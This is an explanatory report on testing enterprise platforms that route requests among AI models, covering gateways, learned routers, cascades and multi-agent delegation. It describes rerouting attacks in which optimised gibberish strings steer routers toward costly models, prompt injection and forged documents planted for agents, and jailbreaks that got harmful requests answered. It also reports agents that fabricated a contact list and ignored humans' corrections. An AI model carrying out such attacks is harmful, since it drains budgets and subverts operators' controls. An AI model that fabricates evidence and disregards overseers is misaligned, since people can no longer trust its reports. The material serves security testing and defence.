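# Testing the Safety and Security of Enterprise Platforms That Route Work Among AI Models

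## What an orchestration platform does with a request

An orchestration platform is software that sits between a company's applications and several AI models and routes each piece of work to a model or agent. Most of the models are large language models, which take in text and return text. Companies usually rent them from providers such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google and pay by the token, a short piece of text. An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can look things up and take actions as well as answer.

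A company with one application and one model doesn't need an orchestration platform. The application holds the provider's key, sends its text and reads the reply. Direct connections become harder to manage as the company adds applications and models. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes PayPal's platform, which serves more than 12,000 developers and handles roughly 200 billion tokens a day across over 100 models. According to the paper, when every application connects directly to every provider, provider keys spread through the company and nobody has a central place to revoke them.

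### One refund query, step by step

Suppose a customer tells a shop's chat assistant that a parcel arrived broken and asks for a refund. The chat application adds its standing instructions to the message and sends both to the gateway, the part of the platform that receives every request.

The chat application sends the gateway the text, a credential that identifies the application, and the name of a model. PayPal's gateway checks the credential, looks the model up in a registry, checks whether this caller may use it, fetches the provider's key, and then applies rate and spending limits. It forwards the request in the provider's own format with the provider's key attached, which the chat application never holds. Central administrators write most of the rules, and administrators in each business unit can adjust some of them within limits that the central administrators have locked. If the service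 that makes these checks fails, the gateway rejects the request.

Before the text leaves the company, it may pass through an input guardrail. A guardrail is a filter that checks inputs or outputs and blocks, changes or flags them. PayPal's guardrail checks for personal and payment data, using pattern rules and a detection model that runs inside the company. If the customer has typed a card number, the guardrail can block the message, mask the number, or replace it with a realistic fake and restore the real one in the reply. Masking can remove information the model needs, such as a date it must use to apply an age rule. The company chooses the action separately for each use. Other guardrails check for attacks or forbidden topics, and a filter built for one of these jobs may be useless for another.

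The router reads the text of a request and chooses a model. Microsoft sells a router that is a trained language model. In its default mode, it considers every model within a small quality range of the best one for that prompt, for example 1% to 2%, and picks the most cost-effective. Microsoft trains the router and fixes the list of models for each version, while the customer chooses a mode and can restrict the list. The restricted list also applies to failover, the automatic switch to another model when the first is unavailable. The router bases its choice on text alone, so a photograph of the broken parcel does not affect which model receives the request.

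The order of these steps varies. PayPal's gateway can fetch the right key only after the model is specified, so a router must either run earlier or be callable as a model itself. Microsoft's router uses the second approach, so an application calls it as it would any single model.

The chosen model receives the instructions and the customer's message. The company controls what it sends, while the provider controls the model and its version. The model returns either a reply or a request to use a tool. For a refund, it will probably request the order record and the returns policy. Software around the model runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. One refund query can therefore go through this process several times, and the later rounds include text that the customer did not write.

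Tools often have their own gateway. *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (2026) describes one for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. The caller signs in once, the gateway finds the right credential for each tool server, and the servers only have to verify tokens issued by the gateway. The company's tool owners control what each tool can do, but whoever writes the documents a tool reads controls what it returns.

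An agent may pass the job to another agent instead of calling a tool. In customer service, these handoffs tend to be simple. The Gradient Institute interviewed industry representatives from Australia and elsewhere for *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). It found systems in which one agent directs the query to a specialist agent and hands over the entire conversation, often with only one agent active at a time. Other systems have a lead agent that divides the task, gives the parts to subagents and works from their summaries.

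The output guardrail then checks the draft reply and can release, change or stop it. The company sets the policy here too, but a filter that has to read the whole answer makes the customer wait, because models otherwise send their replies piece by piece as they generate them. By default, PayPal's gateway does not delay any piece for an outside check.

The last step is to log the request. PayPal records the caller, the model requested, the tokens and the cost for every request, including blocked ones. An earlier version kept these records in a queue in memory and silently lost some when the queue filled up or a customer disconnected. *Institutional AI Sovereignty Through Gateway Architecture* (2025) describes a gateway at Fontys ICT, part of a Dutch university of applied sciences, that records usage but not content. This protects privacy but makes it harder to reconstruct why an assistant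 approved a bad refund.

### Three kinds of product under one name

Vendors bundle these parts freely. Snowflake's *Building the Modern AI Infrastructure Stack with Cortex AI Gateway* describes a single "gateway" product that combines access to models, automatic routing, control of tools and security guardrails. Newspapers use the term "model orchestration" about as broadly. For testing, it helps to identify what makes the decision and on what basis.

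A gateway to many providers handles each request by rules that people wrote. On PayPal's platform, for example, the caller names a model and the gateway allows or refuses it. The engineers still list routing by cost as future work. A learned router chooses a model by scoring the text of the request, so whoever writes the text has some influence over the choice. In a system of agents that delegate, a model decides partway through a task what to hand over and also writes the recipient's instructions.

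A tester can check a gateway's rules like any other access control, by trying credentials that should fail. To test a router, the tester sends it hostile and unusual text. To test agents, the tester places false or hostile material where one agent will read it, then traces the effects on the others. *Rerouting LLM Routers* (Shafran, Schuster and colleagues, 2025) borrows the networking term "control plane" for any system that orchestrates several models. It calls the property under test "control plane integrity", which means that adversarial inputs cannot subvert the platform's decisions about which models it calls.

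### Why companies adopt them

Cost dominates the news coverage of 2026. Uber reportedly spent its whole AI budget for the year in four months, according to *Rising AI costs drive businesses towards cheaper models* (Soni, 2026). The article also cites a Citi note that puts some Chinese models at 18 cents per million tokens, against an average of $4 for the top models. At those prices, sending easy queries to a cheap model saves significant money. By November, Business Standard's *Enterprises face a reckoning in their AI costs* was describing spending caps at Microsoft and Apple and a wider turn to orchestration. Routing has also attracted investors. In August, Stripe agreed to buy OpenRouter, an intermediary that offers some 400 models, for more than $8 billion, according to *Routing is coming for the frontier AI labs* (Mills, 2026).

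Resilience is another reason to use more than one provider, though a second provider does not guarantee a working one. *Your LLM Fallback Covers One Failure in Three*, an engineer's article in Tech Trenches, notes that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had overlapping outages on September 3, 2026. More routinely, requests fail because they exceed providers' limits on how much a customer may send. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering* reports that 5% of model calls in February 2026 returned an error, and 60% of those errors came from exceeding such limits; in March the figures were 2% and almost a third. Datadog sells monitoring software, and its data come from its own customers, who use the cloud more than most companies do.

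Companies also want to be free to change provider. At Fontys, when a provider retires a model, staff edit the gateway's settings without changing the application that users see. This mostly saves integration work, though, and the new model may still perform worse. Playtech's *schimbarea unui model AI nu se face cu un singur click*, a Romanian summary of an October 2026 VentureBeat survey, reports that 47% of respondents said their organisation had replaced the model in a production system within a year. Of those replacements, 45% ended in worse performance, a partial rebuild or a return to the old model.

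Enforcing policy centrally may be the most lasting reason to use an orchestration platform. Fontys wanted spending caps and a preference for European hosting to apply automatically, because users forget guidance.

Agents that coordinate several models are more common than agents that delegate to other agents. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed practitioners between July and October 2025 and found that 59% of agents in production or pilots coordinated more than one model. Reasons included cost and the need to keep an old model running because a newer one had broken a team's workflows. Only 86 systems qualified for the analysis, and the respondents probably lean towards the researchers' own networks. The Gradient Institute found in mid-2026 that few organisations connect agents by design, with coding tools the main exception.

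### Who might attack, and from where

| Adversary | Starting point | Steps within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Outside user | A text box | Input guardrail, router and model; tools only through what the model does |
| Author of a document an agent reads | A file, web page, email or support ticket | Model and subagents, through tool results; router and guardrails if they process those results |
| Low-privileged employee | A valid internal credential | Gateway permissions and budgets, everything an outside user reaches, and often the shared documents |
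| Dishonest intermediary | The link between company and provider | Choice of model, text in both directions, usage reports and bills |
| Whoever compromises the platform's software | The code or the secrets it stores | Potentially every step, including the log |

Shafran and colleagues assume only that the attacker is an outside user and that the application inserts some of that user's text into the requests it sends. The attacker may want to run up the victim's bill, or to get the strong model's answers at a price that covers costs only if most queries go to the weak one.

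Someone who writes a document that the platform reads may never contact the platform. The best-known method of attack is prompt injection, in which someone places text in material a model reads and the model treats it as an instruction. An outside user can try the same thing directly in the chat window. A document can also do harm without containing instructions. Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, planted files in a store that agents searched for answers. Explicit instructions to the reader failed everywhere they tried them, but forged records that looked like records often worked. A guardrail that checks only for instructions would have no grounds for blocking a false returns policy.

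PayPal's gateway has several precautions against misuse by employees. It returns the same error for a model that does not exist and for one the caller is not allowed to use, so an employee cannot find restricted models by guessing names. Nobody can approve their own policy change. The gateway also ignores request numbers that callers supply, because a forged number could corrupt the usage records.

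A dishonest intermediary is harder to catch because it produces much of the evidence. Existing gateways generally rely on trust in the operator to carry out and report routing decisions, according to *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026). The platform's own software can also be compromised. In October 2026, attackers published a malicious version of LiteLLM, a widely used gateway, that was built to steal credentials. PayPal's engineers acknowledge that their gateway is a high-value target because it handles credentials for every provider.

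### Reading a test result

Two rates are common in this field. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that achieve a stated goal. The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that a guardrail flags.

Suppose a team sends the refund assistant 100 attack messages and 900 honest ones, and the attacker's goal is a refund that the shop's policy forbids. The input guardrail blocks 80 of the attacks and, by mistake, 27 of the honest messages. Of the 20 attacks that get through, 5 end in a forbidden refund. The attack success rate is 5% if the team counts all 100 attacks, or 25% if it counts only the 20 that reached the model. Both figures are correct, so readers can't tell what a reported rate means unless the report gives the denominator. If the attacker's goal were instead to reach the expensive model, the same 100 messages would give a different rate.

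Even a false positive rate of 3% (27 in 900) can block far more legitimate messages than attacks, because real traffic contains a far smaller share of attacks than a test set does. If the shop receives 100,000 messages a day and 10 of them are attacks, the guardrail stops about 8 attacks and about 3,000 messages from honest customers.

### Why tests of each model leave the question open

Safety test results for individual models are not enough to show how safe a platform is. Some parts of the platform, including the router, are outside the model pool, the set of models from which the router may choose. The router has its own weaknesses, and Shafran and colleagues treat its robustness as a separate problem from that of the models behind it. The model that answers a request may also not be the one that was tested. With automatic updates on, for example, Microsoft's router changes its set of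 models whenever a new version arrives. Even a fixed model can behave differently once it has tools, so *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents, treats safety as a property of a model working through particular control software in a particular environment.

Combining parts can also create abilities that no single part had. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two agents can together reach a forbidden capability that neither can reach alone. The smallest case has three capabilities, one of which requires the other two. In the shop, one agent might be able to read card records but not send them out, while another can email customers but not see the records. If the two are connected, they can send card numbers outside the shop. The proof shows that this is possible, but not that it is common.

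Agents can mislead one another without an attacker. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes an experiment in which one agent invented a contact list and asked another to use it. The second agent created an empty file whose name implied that it held 93 contacts. The other agents took the file as proof that the list had existed, and the whole group tried to recover it while humans kept telling them there was nothing to recover.

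Wang and Mannby measured how a system's behavior can differ from that of the models in it. They asked 180 questions about invented facts, with several forged documents planted among the genuine ones. When each model searched the files itself, Claude Opus 5, a strong model, gave the false answer once, while Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker one, gave it 136 times. When Opus had to delegate the search to Haiku, the system gave the false answer 75 times, which neither solo result would have predicted. In 18 of those 75 cases, Haiku had answered correctly on its own. When Opus delegated to a second Opus instead, the system never gave the false answer.

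The researchers forced the lead agent to delegate by removing its file tools, so the 75 measures how often delegation failed, not how often an agent would choose to delegate. The strong model, Opus, was also unsafe working alone. Given a different forgery, a notice presented as a correction to an earlier record, it gave the false answer 31 times in 180, and the lead model in OpenAI's Codex did so 172 times.

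## How a router chooses a model

A learned router picks a model before any model has answered. It estimates whether the expensive model would do enough better to be worth its price, using only the text of the request and what it learned in training from earlier requests where people or programs compared the models' answers.

### Two models and a threshold

The simplest pool holds a strong model, which is more capable and dearer, and a weak model, which is less capable and cheaper. The best-known routers for this case come from *RouteLLM* (Ong, Almahairi and colleagues, 2024). They estimate the probability that the strong model would give the better answer, then compare it with a threshold, written α:

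*Use the strong model if P(strong model wins | query) ≥ α. Otherwise use the weak model.*

If the router gives the refund message a probability of 0.35, the message goes to the weak model when α is 0.5 and to the strong one when α is 0.3. A higher threshold saves money but reduces quality. To calibrate the router, an operator decides what share of requests it can afford to send to the strong model, then looks for the α that produces that share on a sample of traffic.

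The probabilities come mainly from human votes, so for these routers a "better" answer is one that visitors to a chat website preferred. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, people type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for one or declare a tie. Ong and colleagues started with about 80,000 of these contests. Few contests involved any given pair of models, so the researchers grouped the models into ten tiers by ranking, counted the top two tiers as strong and the third as weak, and trained the routers on contests between strong and weak models. The training data include the prompt and the winner but not the answers.

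### Many models and a weight on cost

A larger pool needs a rule that can compare any number of models at once. Jitkrittum, Narasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Model Routing for Efficient LLM Inference*, give one. For a request x, the router predicts each model's loss, for example the probability that its answer is wrong. It then adds the model's cost, multiplied by a weight λ, and chooses the model m with the smallest total:

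*predicted loss(x, m) + λ × cost(m)*

Suppose a router can choose among three models that cost 1, 4 and 10 units and have predicted error rates of 30%, 12% and 10% on a request. It multiplies each model's cost by λ, adds the predicted error rate, and picks the model with the lowest total. If λ is zero, cost doesn't count, so the router picks the most expensive model. If λ is 0.01, the totals are 0.31, 0.16 and 0.20, so it picks the middle model. If λ is 0.1, they are 0.40, 0.52 and 1.10, so it picks the cheapest. Jitkrittum and colleagues prove, under a mild technical condition, that a rule of this form is the best possible for a given budget if the loss estimates are correct.

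With only two models, a router following the rule pays for the strong one when the expected drop in loss is at least λ times the difference in price. People often describe routing more loosely as choosing the cheapest model that meets a minimum quality, which can lead to a different choice. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma, 2026) gives an example with two equally common types of request and a budget to upgrade one of them. An upgrade would raise quality from 0.79 to 0.80 on the first type and from 0.81 to 1.00 on the second. A router with a minimum quality of 0.80 would upgrade the first type, gaining 0.01 instead of the 0.19 available on the second.

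The router also has to predict the cost. It can count the tokens in the request exactly, but it can't know the length of the answer in advance, and some models give longer answers than others. *Breaking Model Lock-in* (2026) handles this with a table of expected answer lengths for each model at each level of complexity.

### Four designs for the estimate

RouteLLM includes four ways to estimate which model would win.

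*Similarity ranking* turns the query into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. It then ranks the strong and weak models for that query, giving more weight to votes on similar past queries. A vote on a near-identical query counts about ten times as much as a vote on an unrelated one.

*Matrix factorisation* comes from recommendation systems, which use existing ratings to predict how a viewer would rate a film. The router learns a list of numbers for each model and combines it with the query's embedding to score how well that model would answer. The difference between the two models' scores gives the probability.

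The *BERT classifier* uses BERT, a small language model from 2018 that classifies text instead of writing it. Ong and colleagues retrained the whole model to predict the winner from the query.

The *fine-tuned language model* is Llama 3 8B, a small text-generating model. The researchers trained it to produce a label for the winner as its next token.

They tested the four with GPT-4 as the strong model and Mixtral 8x7B as the weak one. One of their measures is the share of queries a router must send to GPT-4 to close half the gap between the two models' scores. These are the shares on MT Bench, a set of 160 open-ended questions:

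| Design | Trained on votes alone | With GPT-4's judgements added | Running cost per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity ranking | 38% | 23% | $39.26 |
| Matrix factorisation | 25% | 13% | $3.32 |
| BERT classifier | 78% | 20% | $3.19 |
| Fine-tuned language model | 29% | 32% | $5.23 |
| Random choice | 49% | 49% | |

The added data were about 120,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4, which cost around $700. They helped three of the four designs on this measure, and the BERT classifier rose from worse than chance to second place. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across 57 subjects, the routers trained only on votes did about as well as chance. Adding roughly 1,500 MMLU questions to the training data cut the share they needed from about half to between 35% and 41%. The models are long out of date, but the results show how much a router depends on training data that resemble the requests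 it will receive.

### Cascades

A cascade sends each request to a cheap model first and calls a stronger one only if the first answer seems inadequate. FrugalGPT, an early example, tries models in order of price until a checker accepts an answer. Unlike an ordinary router, a cascade can judge an actual answer before deciding whether to use a stronger model. But every request incurs the cost of a call to the cheap model, and requests that go on to a stronger model take longer.

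Elbakoury and colleagues give the average cost of a cascade as A + (1 − a) × B, where A is the cost of the cheap model, B is the cost of the strong one, and a is the share of cheap answers the checker accepts. The cascade saves money only if a is greater than A/B. If the models cost 1 and 10, the checker must accept more than 10% of the cheap model's answers.

The quality of a cascade depends on its checker. Suppose two models are each right half the time, independently of each other. Choosing between them in advance without further information leaves accuracy at 50%, but a perfect checker that escalates only the wrong answers raises it to 75%. Real checkers are weaker. For a model that extracts data from invoices, a checker might confirm that the account number, date and total are present and in the right format, but still accept a wrong account number. Elbakoury and colleagues recommend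 measuring the error rate among accepted answers, because a checker that accepts nearly everything makes the cascade look cheap.

The strong model's average score also poorly predicts its accuracy inside a cascade, where it receives only the requests the cheap model could not handle. Suppose half the requests are easy and half are hard. The cheap model answers all the easy ones correctly, and the strong model would correctly answer all the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones. The strong model's average is 60%, but in the cascade it receives only hard requests and gets 20% of them right. The cascade is right 60% of the time, the same as the strong model alone.

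### What routing saves

Suppose the weak model costs 1 unit per request and the strong model costs 10. If the router sends 30% of requests to the strong model, the average cost is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 3.7 units. That is 63% less than sending everything to the strong model. A cascade that escalates the same 30% costs 4 units, because it runs those requests on both models.

If the router itself costs 0.2 units per request, the average cost rises from 3.7 to 3.9. The most expensive router in RouteLLM added no more than 0.4% to the cost of generating answers with GPT-4, or 0.04 units on this scale. A fixed charge matters more as the weak model gets cheaper, since 0.2 units is 2% of the strong model's price but 20% of the weak model's.

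A bigger error comes from treating all requests as equally long. If the 30% that go to the strong model use three times as many tokens as the rest, the average cost with routing is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 30 = 9.7 units, compared with 16 for sending everything to the strong model. The saving therefore falls from 63% to 39%. Elbakoury and colleagues give an extreme case in which 2% of requests go to a model 25 times as expensive per token and use 100 times as many tokens. The simple formula gives a 17-fold saving, but the actual saving is about 1.5-fold.

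### Microsoft's router

Microsoft's Foundry platform includes a commercial router that applies these ideas. Its catalogue entry, *model-router*, now lists 43 models, including several from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek. The router reads the application's standing instructions, the user's message, the definitions of any tools and the conversation so far. It then estimates which model would do best, applies the customer's chosen mode and forwards the request. Microsoft trained the router on hundreds of thousands of examples and says that the latest user message is usually the most useful signal in a long conversation.

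The customer chooses among three modes rather than setting a threshold. Balanced mode, the default, has a quality band of about 1% to 2%. Cost mode widens the band to about 5% to 6%, and Quality mode takes the top-rated model whatever it costs. Microsoft suggests Quality for work such as legal review and medical summaries, and Cost for high-volume jobs such as sorting content. Unlike the rule with λ, a band excludes any model outside it regardless of price. In Balanced mode, the router would not choose a model 3% worse than the best, even at a twentieth of the price.

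Microsoft lists quality, cost and speed as the router's aims, but not safety. A customer that wants to keep a model away from its users therefore has to leave that model out of the permitted set.

Every response names the model that produced it in a field called "model". *Architecting Cost-Aware LLM Workloads with Model Router in Microsoft Foundry* (syarlagadda, 2026), a post on Microsoft's engineering blog, advises customers to log this field on every call. The log shows which model handled each request, but not why the router chose it. Microsoft also publishes sample code that runs a customer's own prompts through the router and counts how often it selects each model.

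Several details can surprise a customer or a tester:

- As with the photograph of the broken parcel, Microsoft's router ignores images when it chooses, so a hard question about a technical drawing may look easy to it.
- Models differ in how much text they can take in. A very long request succeeds only if the router happens to choose a model with enough room.
- Some reasoning models ignore temperature, the setting that controls how random an answer is. Setting it to zero therefore does not make a test repeatable.
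- In an agent, the router can choose a different model at each turn. Providers often discount text that the same model has recently processed, and a switch between models loses that benefit.
- A change of mode can take up to five minutes to take effect, so a test that starts at once may measure the old mode.

Customers can be charged for both the router and the model it chooses. Microsoft's documentation lists a router charge on input prompts, and syarlagadda says the customer pays the rate of whichever model served the request. An agent resends the whole conversation at every turn, so a charge on input grows as the task goes on.

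### When the calibration traffic is different

Routers can fail even when nobody is trying to mislead them. While preparing their experiments on the RouteLLM routers, Shafran and colleagues used Chatbot Arena data to set thresholds meant to send about half of all queries to the strong model. When they applied those thresholds to MMLU and to GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, about 98% of the queries went to the strong model.

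If the weak model costs 1 unit per request and the strong model costs 10, a company that had budgeted for an even split would expect to pay 5.5 units per request but would pay about 9.8. The researchers fixed the problem by setting new thresholds for each workload, using 1,000 of its own queries. A company would have to do the same if its traffic changed, for example because it connected a new application to the router. Sending too many requests to the weak model would be harder to notice, because the bill would fall and the only sign of a problem would be worse answers.

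Statisticians use "calibrated" in another sense, for predictions that match observed frequencies, and a router can be calibrated in this sense and still be of little use. Elbakoury and colleagues imagine a weak model that is right 90% of the time, a strong model that is right 99% of the time, and a router that cannot tell which requests the weak model will get right. For every request, the router gives the weak model a 90% chance of being right, which is perfectly calibrated. But to reach 98% accuracy overall, it has to send 89% of requests to the strong model. If that model costs 25 times as much, routing saves only about 11%. To save much more, the router has to identify the requests that the weak model will get right.

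Average accuracy can also hide errors concentrated in one type of request. In another example, a cheap model answers 99% of requests correctly, and all its errors are on one type of question about how medicines interact. Sending every request to that model meets a 99% accuracy target but fails every patient who asks that question. Companies can guard against this by setting a minimum quality level for each important group of requests, or by always sending some groups to the strong model.

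### Difficulty or subject matter?

Routing saves money only if the router can recognise an easy request. *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin, 2026), presented at the computational linguistics conference EACL, tests this with a benchmark called DSC, for "Diverse, Simple, and Categorized". Its nine subsets include arithmetic, programming, translation, factual questions and ordinary instructions from real chat logs. Many of the queries are deliberately simple, so the weak model should answer them as well as the strong one. A router that detects difficulty should send these to the weak model, but one that has only learned to treat code and maths as hard will send even simple code and maths queries to the strong model.

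The researchers tested three RouteLLM routers and two commercial ones from Amazon Bedrock. One Bedrock router chooses between two Llama models from Meta and the other between two Claude models from Anthropic. The table gives the share of queries that each router sent to the strong model.

| Router | Easy programming problems | Simple arithmetic | Translation | Writing | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
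| Matrix factorisation | 100% | 100% | 100% | 20% | 4% |
| BERT classifier | 100% | 98% | 94% | 45% | 8% |
| Fine-tuned language model | 100% | 100% | 98% | 55% | 48% |
| Random choice | 51% | 50% | 49% | 55% | 50% |
| Bedrock, Meta models | 24% | 70% | 65% | 75% | 69% |
| Bedrock, Anthropic models | 7% | 64% | 80% | 70% | 10% |

The RouteLLM routers responded to subject matter. Adding mathematical or programming terms to queries on other subjects moved 98% of them, on average, from the weak model to the strong one. Changing the threshold did not solve the problem. Thresholds between 0.6 and 0.8 cut the share of maths queries going to the strong model from 100% to zero, but also pushed other categories, such as role-play, towards the weak model.

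Kassem and colleagues conclude that the commercial routers have the same limitations, but their figures for programming are more favourable. The Anthropic router sent only 7% of the easy programming problems to the strong model. Simple arithmetic and translation still went mostly to the strong model. The test also assumes that the weak models can handle the simple queries. This is plausible for sorting a list of three numbers, but less so for all 540 easy programming problems, given how small the weak models were.

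DSC also includes 200 queries that contain personal information, such as health details and job applications. The router split these fairly evenly between the two models, and the researchers found no cause for concern. But an even split reveals little about privacy, because it doesn't show whether either provider should have received the information.

The researchers tested 50 harmful requests, both as plain text and with two known jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's refusals. Their main router, which uses matrix factorisation, sent between 2% and 16% of them to GPT-4o, depending on the technique, and the rest to Mistral-7B. Mistral-7B complied every time. GPT-4o refused all the plain requests and all those using one of the jailbreaks, but complied with 60% of those using the other.

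Of the 48 harmful requests that went to the weak model, 45 closely resembled examples in the router's training data. Kassem and colleagues suggest that someone could have planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour introduced through training data. A simpler explanation may be that strong models refused such prompts and weak ones answered them. People who wanted an answer would then have voted for the weak model, and the router would have learned to send similar prompts there. Neither routing formula prevents this, because both take their definition of "better" from the training data.

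### What ordinary router benchmarks measure

Most router benchmarks measure whether the chosen model answered correctly and how much it cost. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is one of the largest, with 21 datasets, 33 models and ten routing methods. In one part, routers chose among 20 small models, and *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) reports the average scores. Choosing at random scored 49, using the best single model for every question scored 68, and the best router scored 72. An "oracle", which uses the results to pick a model that answered correctly whenever there was one, would have scored 92.

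A simpler oracle, which picks one model for each dataset, scored 73, just above the best router. Li and colleagues infer that much of what routers gain may come from making broad distinctions, such as telling maths from code, which fits the DSC results. When no more than three models could answer a question, two of the leading routers got it right less than a quarter of the time.

In the part of the benchmark with larger commercial models, routers at best beat GPT-5's accuracy by 4%, or matched it at 32% lower cost. Several routers did worse than using GPT-5 for everything. OpenRouter's automatic router scored 25% lower, although it drew on a different set of models.

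Better training may not improve routers much. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Routing Plateau*, compared 21 routers on five benchmarks and found that the top five differed by an average of only 0.22 percentage points. Even the best were between 11 and 29 points below the oracle. One of the strongest methods was also one of the simplest. It finds the most similar past queries and uses the model that did best on them. Training eight routers on about ten times as much data, with larger text encoders and more extensive training, raised accuracy by an average of 1.24 points. Lu and colleagues argue that routers mostly learn which models are good overall, and that they may need to see part of a model's answer to do better. To check whether the oracle was just benefiting from lucky answers, they asked each model ten times and took the majority result. About 93% of the gap between the routers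 and the oracle remained.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that LLMRouterBench leaves out specialised professional fields, very long inputs and images. Its datasets cover maths, code, logic, knowledge, emotion, instruction following and tool use, but none tests privacy or safety. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026), a survey of the field, credits DSC with extending router evaluation to privacy and safety. On DSC, the matrix factorisation router sent 96% of harmful requests to the weak model. A router could do the same without lowering its score on LLMRouterBench.

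## Inputs that make a router choose the wrong model

A learned router chooses a model based on the request, so whoever writes the request can influence the choice. In a rerouting attack, someone alters an input so that the router sends it to a model it would not otherwise have chosen. Shafran and colleagues first demonstrated this attack in January 2025. By 2026, other researchers had attacked routers that reveal only which model they chose, and cascades that accept images.

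### The policy under attack

Control plane integrity needs a policy to measure against, meaning a rule the operator sets about how the platform may use its models. The main example in Shafran and colleagues is a cap on the strong model. Over q requests, the share that the strong model answers must not exceed a limit ε:

*requests sent to the strong model ÷ q ≤ ε*

An attacker defeats the policy by choosing inputs that push the share above ε. This is easier if the attacker may send anything, and harder if the attacker must start with a given set of questions and alter them so that the share exceeds ε while the strong model's answers stay much the same. Every reply can be correct and harmless, in which case a guardrail that checks outputs won't detect the attack.

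A cap on the overall share of requests sent to the strong model can also hold while an attack succeeds. Suppose the cap is 50% and the router sends 45% of honest requests to the strong model. One user writes 500 of the day's 10,000 requests and manipulates the router into sending all of them to the strong model. The overall share rises only to 47.75%. The company would have to measure each user's share as well to notice the attack.

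### What the attacker gains

Some attackers may only want to run up the victim's bill. In the earlier example with models that cost 1 and 10 units, routing brought the average down to 3.7 units per request. An attacker who always reaches the strong model costs the company 10 units per request. If that attacker sends a tenth of all traffic, the total bill rises by 17%. The increase is largest where the router normally sends almost everything to the weak model, because each rerouted request then costs ten times as much.

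Other attackers want the strong model's answers for less than they cost to produce. Suppose an application charges 5 units per query and the strong model uses 10 units' worth of computing to answer one. A user who reaches the strong model every time pays half the cost of the answers and could resell them. This attacker needs the text added to the query to leave the answer intact, whereas someone trying to run up the bill doesn't care about the answer.

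Attackers have a less obvious reason to lower the quality of answers, since users usually gain nothing from worse answers to their own questions. *RerouteGuard* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) therefore assumes an attacker who sits between the user and the platform and alters other people's requests. Such an attacker could also change the question itself, so rerouting adds little to what they can already do. The only users who gain from being sent to the weak model are those making harmful requests, which it refuses less often.

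In an agent, the added text might come from a document, because a router that reads the whole conversation also reads tool results. Shafran and colleagues suggested studying indirect attacks on routing but did not test any.

### Why added text moves the score

A router scores a request using all of its words and the associations it learned in training, with no separate measure of difficulty. Words unrelated to the question also affect the score, which is why Kassem and colleagues could move easy queries to the strong model by adding a few mathematical terms.

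Shafran and colleagues automated the search for such words. Their program starts with a short string of arbitrary tokens, tries replacing one token at a time, and keeps whichever version gets the highest score from the router. The resulting string looks like gibberish to a person. On one graphics card, the search took an average of 6 to 31 minutes, depending on the router.

The same string works on questions the attacker has not yet thought of. The researchers searched for the string with no question attached, then put it in front of many different questions. Adding a question often lowered the string's score, but the two together still tended to score higher than the question alone.

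Telling a router to treat a query as complex mostly fails to get the strong model. The researchers tried four such instructions. Against the matrix factorisation router, none of them moved any queries from the weak model to the strong one, and they moved between 31% and 100% of the strong model's queries to the weak one, depending on the wording and the benchmark. One wording worked almost perfectly against the BERT classifier, but these routers are trained to score text rather than follow instructions. A filter that looks for instructions would miss a string of gibberish.

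Zhang and colleagues studied how the strings affect the router built on a fine-tuned language model by comparing the internal numbers it computes for different kinds of query. The numbers for simple queries with a string attached were close to those for unaltered complex queries and well away from those for unaltered simple ones.

How an attacker searches depends on what they know:

- With full knowledge of the router, including its internal parameters, an attacker can calculate which replacements are likely to raise the score most.
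- With partial knowledge, such as the score alone, the attacker has to try replacements and see.
- With no knowledge, the attacker can build the text against a different router and hope that it carries over. Lin, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Life-Cycle Routing Vulnerabilities of LLM Router*, had GPT-4o pick out what complex requests have in common and write a generic opening in that style, which reads as normal English.

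Shafran and colleagues call their own search "white-box", but Zhang and colleagues call it "gray-box" because it uses only scores.

### The first tests

Shafran and colleagues attacked the four RouteLLM routers, with thresholds set to send about half of each benchmark's queries to the strong model. They made ten strings for each router and added them to the start of 72 open-ended questions from MT-Bench, 100 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and 100 maths problems from GSM8K. The table shows the share of queries originally sent to the weak model that moved to the strong one.

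| Router | MT-Bench | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity ranking | 100% | 90% | 98% |
| Matrix factorisation | 100% | 78% | 100% |
| BERT classifier | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fine-tuned language model | 73% | 95% | 94% |

No query moved the other way. Random tokens chosen without a search moved between 6% and 97% of queries, so odd text has some effect by itself, but the search made the effect far more reliable.

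The strings did little harm to the answers, so they would suit someone seeking cheap access to the strong model. On GSM8K, where the strong model was much better than the weak one, accuracy rose from 44–50% to 63–67%. On MMLU, where the two models were nearly equal, accuracy barely changed. In some replies, the model remarked on a jumble of characters but still answered the question.

Strings built against one router also worked on others, though less well. On average, they moved 57% of the weak model's MMLU queries and 73% of its GSM8K queries. For the least effective pair of routers on MMLU, they moved 16%. Lengthening the strings from 10 tokens to 50 raised the average across all three benchmarks from 70% to 84%.

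In late 2024, the researchers tried the same 40 strings on commercial routers whose workings they could not see. They set one router, Unify, to split the MT-Bench questions about evenly between GPT-4o and the weaker Mixtral 8x7B. With the strings, Unify moved between 79% and 91% of Mixtral's questions to GPT-4o. The cost of the 72 questions rose by a factor of about 1.7, from $0.13 to around $0.22.

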